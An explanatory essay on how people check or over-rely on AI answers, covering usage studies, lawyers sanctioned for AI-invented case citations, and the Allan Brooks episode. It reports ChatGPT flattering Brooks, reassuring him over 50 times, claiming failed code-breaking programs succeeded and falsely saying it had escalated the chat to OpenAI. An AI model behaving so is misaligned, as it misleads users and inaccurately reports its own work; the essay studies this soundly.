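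That conclusion is plausible when both have the same information, as in Microsoft's study, where the AI and the physicians learned about each case by questioning the same simulation. The study therefore compares how well they choose questions and reason from the answers. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish any effect on patients, and Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test the system there. The comparison also left out specialists, who usually handle cases this hard.

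A doctor in a clinic may have seen something that nobody has told the AI. Imagine that a patient has pain on one side of the chest, and that the AI, working from a typed description, suggests a strained muscle. The doctor lifts the patient's shirt, finds a band of blisters and thinks of shingles. To weigh this, the doctor needs to ask how much more likely the finding is if their own diagnosis is right than if the AI's is. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it divides the odds in the AI's favour:

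new odds for the AI = 8.7 ÷ likelihood ratio

If the blisters are 50 times as likely with shingles as with a strained muscle, the doctor is about 5.7 times as likely as the AI to be right. If the doctor only feels that the patient looks too ill for a strained muscle, and patients look that ill only twice as often with shingles, the AI is still more than 4 times as likely to be right. Strong enough private evidence justifies overruling even a much more accurate AI. The private evidence in Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment was usually strong enough because they had set the weights that way.

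A doctor can often avoid the problem by telling the AI about the blisters, which is a better check than asking the same question again. If the AI now suggests shingles, the two agree. If it takes the blisters into account and still suggests another diagnosis, the doctor no longer has evidence the AI lacks and has more reason to reconsider. The hiring participants, by contrast, had no way to give the AI the personality score. Doctors also have impressions they can't easily put into words, and they have to judge from experience how often such impressions have been right.

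## How often users check AI answers in everyday use

Experiments show how people handle questions that researchers choose, but everyday users ask their own questions, often know something about the subject and can stop to look things up. To study everyday use, researchers analyse records of real conversations and web searches, or ask users about their habits. The records contain few visible checks, though most users say they check at least some of the time. Neither source shows how many unchecked answers were worth checking.

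### Questions and objections in conversations

For its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. It used a model to identify which of 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilful use appeared in each conversation. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%.

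In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or something similar. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but evaluated the results less.

| Behaviour | All conversations | With a product | Without a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioning the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticing missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

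Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations with a product than in those without one, or about 40% less common in relative terms. Questioning the reasoning was 3.1 points less common before rounding, or about 19% in relative terms. These figures compare sets of conversations and don't measure the share of users who check answers.

Anthropic suggests that a polished product may seem to need no further checking. It adds that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that users may test the product outside the conversation. Someone who asks for a program will usually run it, which is a better check than asking Claude to justify the code. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence that people are less careful with finished work.

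Anthropic also found that users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they built on earlier answers and in 3.2% of those where they did not, a ratio of 5.6. This also compares conversations, not people. The two behaviours overlap, since someone who disputes an answer has not simply accepted it and moved on. Longer conversations also offer more chances to object. The ratio does not show that encouraging people to follow up would make them more critical. A user can also spend a long conversation elaborating a false belief.

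*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found more scrutiny in a much larger collection of conversations, most of which users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers between 2023 and 2025. The paper examined 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

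This rate is higher partly because it leaves out answers that received no reply, including the last answer in a conversation. If we assume that each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, users visibly questioned or disputed about 18% of all answers, including those with nothing to check:

(0.287 × 368,644) ÷ (489,283 + 98,007) ≈ 0.18

Here 489,283 is the number of answers that did receive a reply. Conversations that consisted of one question and one answer are missing altogether.

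Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most critical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. This group included about 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason is that faulty code often fails when someone runs it, while a false sentence in an essay causes no such failure.

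Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is not an independent check. A user's correction can be better evidence of checking, because the user may have run a test or consulted a source first. But Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the corrections were right.

Many conversations also contain nothing that needs checking. *WildClaims* (2025) analysed 3,000 ChatGPT conversations and estimated that 18% to 51% contained factual claims that needed checking, depending on the method. Other methods gave a range as high as 32% to 76%. If the first range held for Claude, and all the fact-checking Anthropic observed was in such conversations, users would have checked facts in 17% to 48% of the conversations that needed it. This is only a rough guide, because the two samples come from different services and Anthropic excluded brief exchanges, but it shows how much the base rate depends on what people were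 doing.

### Clicks on sources

Clicking on a source is a more specific sign of checking than a sceptical reply, but many chatbot answers contain no links. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, or about 21% after allowing for false matches. Only 1.3% contained a written web address. The records do not preserve every link that users saw, so the true gap between appeals to authority and links may be smaller.

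Google's AI summaries list sources, but people rarely click them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is based on the browsing of 900 American adults, who made about 69,000 different searches in March 2025. About 18% of these searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of their visits to such pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

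People usually open a page to find an answer when there is no summary, but when there is one, they may already have an answer and open an ordinary result to check it. The fall from 15% to 8% therefore does not mean that people checked half as often. Checks could account for anything from none to all of the 9% of visits on which people clicked either kind of link.

The summaries appeared more often for long queries and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the differences remained after they accounted for the form of the query and each person's habits. They do not claim that the summaries caused the differences.

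A randomised experiment provides causal evidence that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for the group without summaries. This is a 38% reduction, or 39.8% in a June 2026 revision reported by PPC Land. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often.

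Removing the summaries did not measurably change how easy people found it to get information or how they rated the results. This is hard to interpret, because a person who accepts a wrong summary may be satisfied with it. The experiment shows that summaries replace visits to websites, but it does not measure whether people form more false beliefs.

Agarwal and Sen also recorded far more clicking than Pew did, both with and without summaries. They counted clicks per search rather than the share of visits with a click, and they studied different people's Google use almost a year later. Pew may also have missed some clicks. It inferred them from the next page a person visited, using search results and summaries that it collected in April and that may have differed from what the person saw. It matched only the first three sources in each summary, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone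 may show no sources until the user taps to see more. The 1% figure is therefore less certain than the conclusion that people seldom open a summary's sources.

People may click few references even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students clicked references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, and hovered over them at a rate of about 22%. These rates are very uncertain because the sample was so small, and some participants may have known the answers or learned enough from a preview.

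*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied over 200,000 queries to Asta, a system that answers scientific questions with citations. Users can open a card showing the passage behind a claim without leaving the answer. They engaged more with citations as they gained experience. But the researchers treat a click through to a paper mainly as a sign of satisfaction, because users who clicked were more likely to return. The logs record the same click whether a scientist opens a paper to test a claim, read more or cite it.

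### What users say about checking

Surveys give a more favourable picture. In May 2025, *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they verified some of the AI's answers but not all, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had written about the topic. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

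On a five-point scale, the respondents rated AI answers slightly above neutral for accuracy (3.39) and trustworthiness (3.14). They were also close to neutral on whether they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10) and whether they fact-checked only when something seemed obviously false (3.12). About 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

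The low click rates and people's reports of checking can both be accurate, because the survey counts people while the logs count conversations or page visits. Someone who asks 100 questions a month and checks eight of the answers can truthfully say that they sometimes check, yet a log would show them accepting 92% of the answers. The most common method reported, searching online, also leaves no trace in a chatbot's records. Some people probably do exaggerate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible.

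Someone who doubts AI answers in general can still have good reasons not to check a particular one. Suppose they think that a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, that a search would take 50 cents' worth of their time and catch 80% of errors, and that a mistake would cost $2. The search is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $2 = 32 cents, so skipping it is sensible. If a mistake would cost $100, the same search is worth $16. When people distrust AI answers but rarely check them, this suggests over-reliance only if they also skip checks when the stakes are high, which neither the surveys nor the logs measure directly.

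*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do it reported more, and they also tended to find critical thinking more effortful, particularly when evaluating and applying the AI's answers.

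The workers said they thought critically to improve the quality of their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. Time pressure, a narrow view of what their job required and unfamiliar subjects made them less likely to do so. People are least able to spot errors unaided in unfamiliar subjects, so they may scrutinize answers least in some of the cases where an outside source would help most.

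The survey found associations, which do not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. Workers may have been confident in the AI because it had done that kind of task well before, which would be a good reason to check less. Lee and colleagues relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking, and defined critical thinking to include setting goals and combining ideas as well as checking. They warn against inferring too much from the finished work, because a person who uses an AI's text without editing it may have considered it carefully and found nothing to change.

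### Turning usage records into evidence of over-reliance

Researchers would first need to follow the same people across chatbots, search engines and other software to identify over-reliance in everyday use. They could then see whether someone who left a chat without replying went on to open an official website or run the code the chatbot gave them. They could also ask short questions soon afterwards to learn why someone opened a source, and whether they checked the answer in ways that browsing records miss, such as asking a colleague or comparing it with what they already knew.

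Researchers would also need experts to grade a sample of the answers, including answers that nobody questioned. Without those grades, a low rate of objections could mean either that users miss errors or that there are few errors to find. Anthropic describes one of its categories as questioning Claude's reasoning when it "doesn't hold up", but its report does not give the number of conversations in which the reasoning was faulty.

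Finally, researchers would need to know what people did with the answer and how much they would have lost if it was wrong. They could then apply Fok and Weld's strategy standard to each kind of question. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on two kinds of question, and a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. The check is then worth, on average, 8% of the loss from a wrong answer.

| Question | Loss if wrong | Value of a check | Is skipping it over-reliance? |
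|---|---|---|---|
| Which actor was in a film | $2 | $0.16 | No |
| Whether a bill is due this week | $60 | $4.80 | Yes |

These verdicts assume that users could reasonably be expected to know roughly how accurate the chatbot is, so researchers would also have to ask users to estimate its accuracy before they saw the answer.

To get the comparison that ordinary logs lack, researchers could randomly remove AI summaries from some people's searches, as Agarwal and Sen did. They could then test what people with and without summaries believed about the question and what they decided. If people who saw a summary made more errors, and a brief look at a source would have prevented those errors, that would be good evidence of over-reliance outside the laboratory. If they made no more errors and saved time, many of the source visits they skipped would have been unnecessary.

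## Court filings with cases that do not exist

Unlike chat logs, court records show how a lawyer used a chatbot's answer in a filing and, if a judge found the answer false, what the consequences were. Lawyers are trained to look cases up, and their opponents have a reason to look for errors.

Checking that a cited case exists takes minutes. Lawyers support arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation gives the place where the decision is published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which publishes decisions of American federal appeals courts. Anyone who can open that page can see whether the case is there. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer.

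In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to check their legal claims. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that its legal claims have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer can be wrong about the law without breaking the rule. The rule is similar to Fok and Weld's strategy standard because it concerns what the lawyer should have done before knowing the result.

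### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known instance, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had missed the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases to support the argument that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was "a super search engine".

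*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, quotes Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, then wrote "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with invented cases. When Schwartz searched his firm's research service, he found two of the cases ChatGPT had named, but he could not find the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

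A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it for style. He did not look up any of the cases because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. Hardwig's defence of deference applies only if someone in the chain has the evidence, and nobody did here.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel ordered copies, and the plaintiff's two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* text starts with a man's wrongful death and then describes a passenger who missed his flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

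Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". It is unclear whether he asked before filing, as people often retell it. In his first affidavit, Schwartz implied that the answer had reassured him before he submitted anything. In his second, he said he asked after Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's warning.

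### Decisions from 2026

Three years later, lawyers were still defending invented cases after opponents had found them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, an appeal over a mortgage foreclosure. The defence lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist, and the other side's lawyer noticed. The defence called these citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. In its reply brief, the defence admitted "a serious error" but cited still more, bringing the total to 23. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fake citations. It also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

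The lawyer had told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, which did not impress the judges, as NYSBA reports. It is also a poor standard for a brief. If each of 20 citations has a 90% chance of being accurate, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 are accurate is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes. The judge fined all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to an *ABA Journal* report quoted by Currier. Neither side had checked its own brief, even though the other side had a reason to search it for errors.

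Federal appeals courts have based penalties partly on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes two such rulings from 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they asked to correct the brief. The size of a sanction is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance, because part of it is for concealment.

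### The count of known cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material generated by AI. In a few entries, nobody confirmed that AI was used. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 entries in November 2026. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives an early figure.

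| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total keeps rising, but Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 are falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. These figures will probably grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but lists only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new entries must be decisions from earlier quarters. The fall is real only if it remains after such additions.

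As of 12 October, 1,492 entries were from the United States. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts ordered a payment in 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000, and 116 are flagged for a professional sanction.

The split does not show that laypeople check less than lawyers. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports conference panelists' estimate that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer, which would make laypeople's 59% share low. Lawyers, however, file more documents and cite more cases. Checking also costs laypeople more. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that commercial legal databases can charge up to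 $100 per query and that free ones are incomplete. Laypeople also often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, so some may have been more misinformed than careless.

### Judges and prosecutors who did not check

A trial judge in Georgia ruled for a party whose argument rested on cases that AI had apparently invented. An appeals court threw out the order in 2025. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the trial judge's order as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. American judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyers, so a fake case can end up in a ruling if the judge does not look it up.

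Judges can also introduce such errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* lists judges and district attorneys among the sources of fake citations, and links to a report about a judge whose case was reassigned after a ruling contained AI-generated errors. According to Saxena, more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, though that figure includes uses with no bearing on a ruling.

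In England, a senior prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*, which understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, she relied on that response without opening a source to check it.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

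A brief can cite only real cases and still misstate the law. Someone has to read the decision to find the error, whereas a search is usually enough to expose an invented case. Charlotin's database also includes misrepresented cases, but only when a court has noticed them, so it probably misses more misrepresented cases than invented ones. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

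Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. The cases were real, but the brief described them inaccurately. He removed the quotation marks without checking the argument, so the inaccurate descriptions remained. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500.

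Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do this checking. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real appeal briefs: non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also included AI-written summaries of rulings. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84% of the errors. It caught 83% of the misstated rulings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers (free databases often lack page numbers). Fewer than half of its warnings were correct. In a different setup, Claude Opus 4.8 found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were correct.

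A missing record does not prove that a case is fake. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no result in the free database CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

### Error rates of the tools

Liu and colleagues also gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake or attached to the wrong case. The share fell to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which leaves more to check. Charlotin attributes the recent fall in entries to better AI. That is compatible with the study's results, because the newest model tested is from 2025 and lawyers may have switched to better models since.

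Specialist tools retrieve real legal sources before answering, which should prevent most invented cases but not misreadings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that reported hallucinations in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers. That includes answers that cite a real source for something it does not support. The rate therefore cannot be compared directly with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations, and the tools have changed since they were tested.

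Lawyers have still got into trouble with these tools. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which is made by the publisher of Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill. A lawyer has better reason to trust a tool that retrieves its sources than to trust a general chatbot. The tool's links also make checking easier, but Kim and colleagues found that many people never open such links for ordinary factual questions.

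### What a random audit would add

The database cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divided an earlier count by all American cases filed since 2023 and got about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Most of those cases may have involved no AI, and the count leaves out fakes that nobody caught.

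Estimates of AI use vary widely:

- Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 and almost none from before the spread of AI. Stanford HAI cautions that the training data for commercial detectors may not have included legal writing.
- *The New Pro Se* estimates 13.9% for recent complaints that people without lawyers wrote without a standard form, in two groups of federal cases.
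- Stanford HAI found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. Depending on the settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints.

All three suggest rapid growth, which alone could have produced many of the new entries even if each AI-assisted filing had become less likely to cite a fake case. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for them. The rise in entries up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that lawyers became more careless.

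Researchers could estimate how often briefs cite invented cases, without having to detect AI use, by looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs. The sample would include some briefs from before 2022 as a baseline, because people make citation errors too. Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten in briefs written before chatbots. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, a sample of 2,000 would turn up about 20, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Comparing those briefs with the rulings in the same cases would show how often judges and opponents miss a fake. Lawyers could then read a smaller sample of the cited cases to estimate how often briefs misstate real ones.

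*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) has already audited scientific references on this scale. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were fake. But automated audits can be badly wrong. An earlier estimate was that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fake, but *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) used the reference lists in the source files and found a rate of about 0.14%. People would have to confirm every suspected fake from a checker that wrongly flags a quarter of the real court cases missing from a free database.

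### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Fines did not stop the growth in these filings between 2023 and 2025, and one federal court wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Penalties have since become much larger in some cases. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found his fake citations, after the judge had ended the case as a punishment. Other courts are lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that a Seventh Circuit majority only urged a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that New York judges do not impose large fines on people without lawyers.

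A fine also has little effect on someone who believes the chatbot almost never invents cases. Suppose that one fake citation in ten leads to a $3,000 penalty, and that looking up a case always reveals a fake. The fine alone then makes the check worth

0.0657 × 0.1 × $3,000 ≈ $20

per citation at GPT-5.1's error rate. To a lawyer who thinks that only one citation in 1,000 is fake, the same check seems worth 30 cents, and doubling the fine raises that to 60 cents. Learning the true error rate would change the calculation far more. This leaves out the lawyer's reputation and the harm to the client, which can be larger than the fine. But an invented citation does not always lose the case. Charlotin told AFP, for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

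The fall in entries during 2026 could reflect sanctions, better models, wider use of citation checkers, or judges no longer writing about a single fake case. Better models became available to lawyers everywhere at about the same time, while courts raised their penalties at different times. Audits of filings in several courts, before and after each raised its penalties, could therefore separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models.

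## Scientific theories that amateurs develop with chatbots

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in minutes, but checking a new theory means deriving a prediction and testing it, or finding a specialist willing to read it. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent three weeks developing such a theory with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

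The New York Times analysed Brooks's ChatGPT history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the investigation. In 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

### From a question about pi to a new mathematics

Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he told the Times. On 6 May his son showed him a video about the digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks its tone changed here from fairly accurate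 to flattering.

Over the next few days, a vague idea about numbers and time became a theory in which numbers "emerge" rather than being fixed. According to Futurism, Brooks and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" because "temporal math" was too close to an existing field. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could help with logistics, astronomy, cryptography and quantum physics.

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks could not tell that this was false. Believing that the world's computer security was in danger, he sent warnings to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at an American federal agency replied, and he or she asked for proof. The silence from everyone else was a reason to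 doubt the findings, but ChatGPT told Brooks that they had not replied because the findings were so serious.

The silence still bothered Brooks. He asked ChatGPT whether the theory could be a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the theory and what it could supposedly do to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with Gemini's estimate, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real.

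Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, looked at the material for the Times and was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. That gives him a financial interest in blaming ChatGPT, but the transcript records what he and ChatGPT wrote before the lawsuit.

### Why fifty reassurances were worth so little

Brooks doubted the theory throughout. Eight hours after his question about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had not finished high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

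The model generated each of these answers from the conversation so far. On the first evening, it contained a remark about dimensions and some praise for it. Two weeks later, the conversation contained a named theory, a list of applications and a report of broken encryption, and a reply that dismissed the theory would have contradicted all of it. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on what has already happened in a scene. Starting a new chat did not necessarily help, because ChatGPT's memory feature could bring in material from earlier ones.

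Because ChatGPT was sycophantic, it left out most of the objections that might have changed the conversation's direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript and analyzed parts of it with automated classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed together. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Zeff gives no figures for ordinary conversations, so it is unclear how unusual these rates were.

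The technical language made it hard to see that nobody had tested anything. Tao said the material blurred the precise meanings of mathematical terms with their informal ones. A simple way to test the encryption claim was to have a stranger encrypt a short message and see whether the method could recover it. ChatGPT's reports of its own simulations took the place of this test.

The likelihood ratio used in the shingles example also shows why asking the same chatbot again added so little evidence. Suppose that a chatbot always reassures people whose theories are right and reassures 95% of those whose theories are wrong. One reassurance multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Fifty independent reassurances would multiply the odds by about 13, which would raise a theory's probability from one in a million to about one in 77,000. But ChatGPT produced Brooks's later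 reassurances from a conversation that included the earlier ones, so they were not independent, and together they were only slightly stronger evidence than the first.

Brooks chose a check whose chance of catching an error (d in the rule for when checking is worthwhile) was close to zero. He could have asked Gemini at any time, and it would have taken a few minutes, so relying on ChatGPT's word for three weeks was over-reliance. The mistake was understandable, because he did not know about sycophancy and ChatGPT had usually been helpful on everyday subjects.

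Gemini succeeded mainly because it had not taken part in the conversation. The Times gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined it. A different company's model is therefore a poor check if it reads the same history. Gemini also had only Brooks's description, so it judged the claims largely by how implausible they were. It might have given the same answer about a real discovery that sounded equally extravagant.

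Adler himself nearly believed a false claim by ChatGPT. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him repeatedly that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, knew of no such ability but found the claims convincing enough to wonder whether the company had added it. He asked OpenAI, which said it had not. Brooks had no comparable source to ask about chronoarithmics, and the experts he wrote to did not answer.

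### Agreement and confidence in a number game

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how much a chatbot contributes to false confidence, which a single case cannot show. They used a much smaller problem than a scientific theory, asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the set everyone started with, 2-4-6, suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that increase by two. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds.

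The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% |

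People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule one fifth as often as people who saw random sets. Confidence rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to be sycophantic.

Batista and Griffiths explain this without assuming that people are biased or careless. Suppose all the numbers are between 1 and 20, and someone guesses "even numbers increasing by two". Only eight sets fit this guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule, counting different orders and repeated numbers. If the chatbot picked sets at random, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the narrow guess as under the true rule, so seeing it would be a good reason to become more confident. But a chatbot that picks sets to suit the guess will show 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the set is not evidence for either. Someone who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses will grow more confident with each round.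 On average across many users, the share who believe the true rule does not increase.

Random sets help because many rule out the narrow guess immediately. Sets chosen to contradict the guess helped less, perhaps because they suggested another narrow rule. The researchers' example, 2-8-14, rules out steps of two but fits steps of six.

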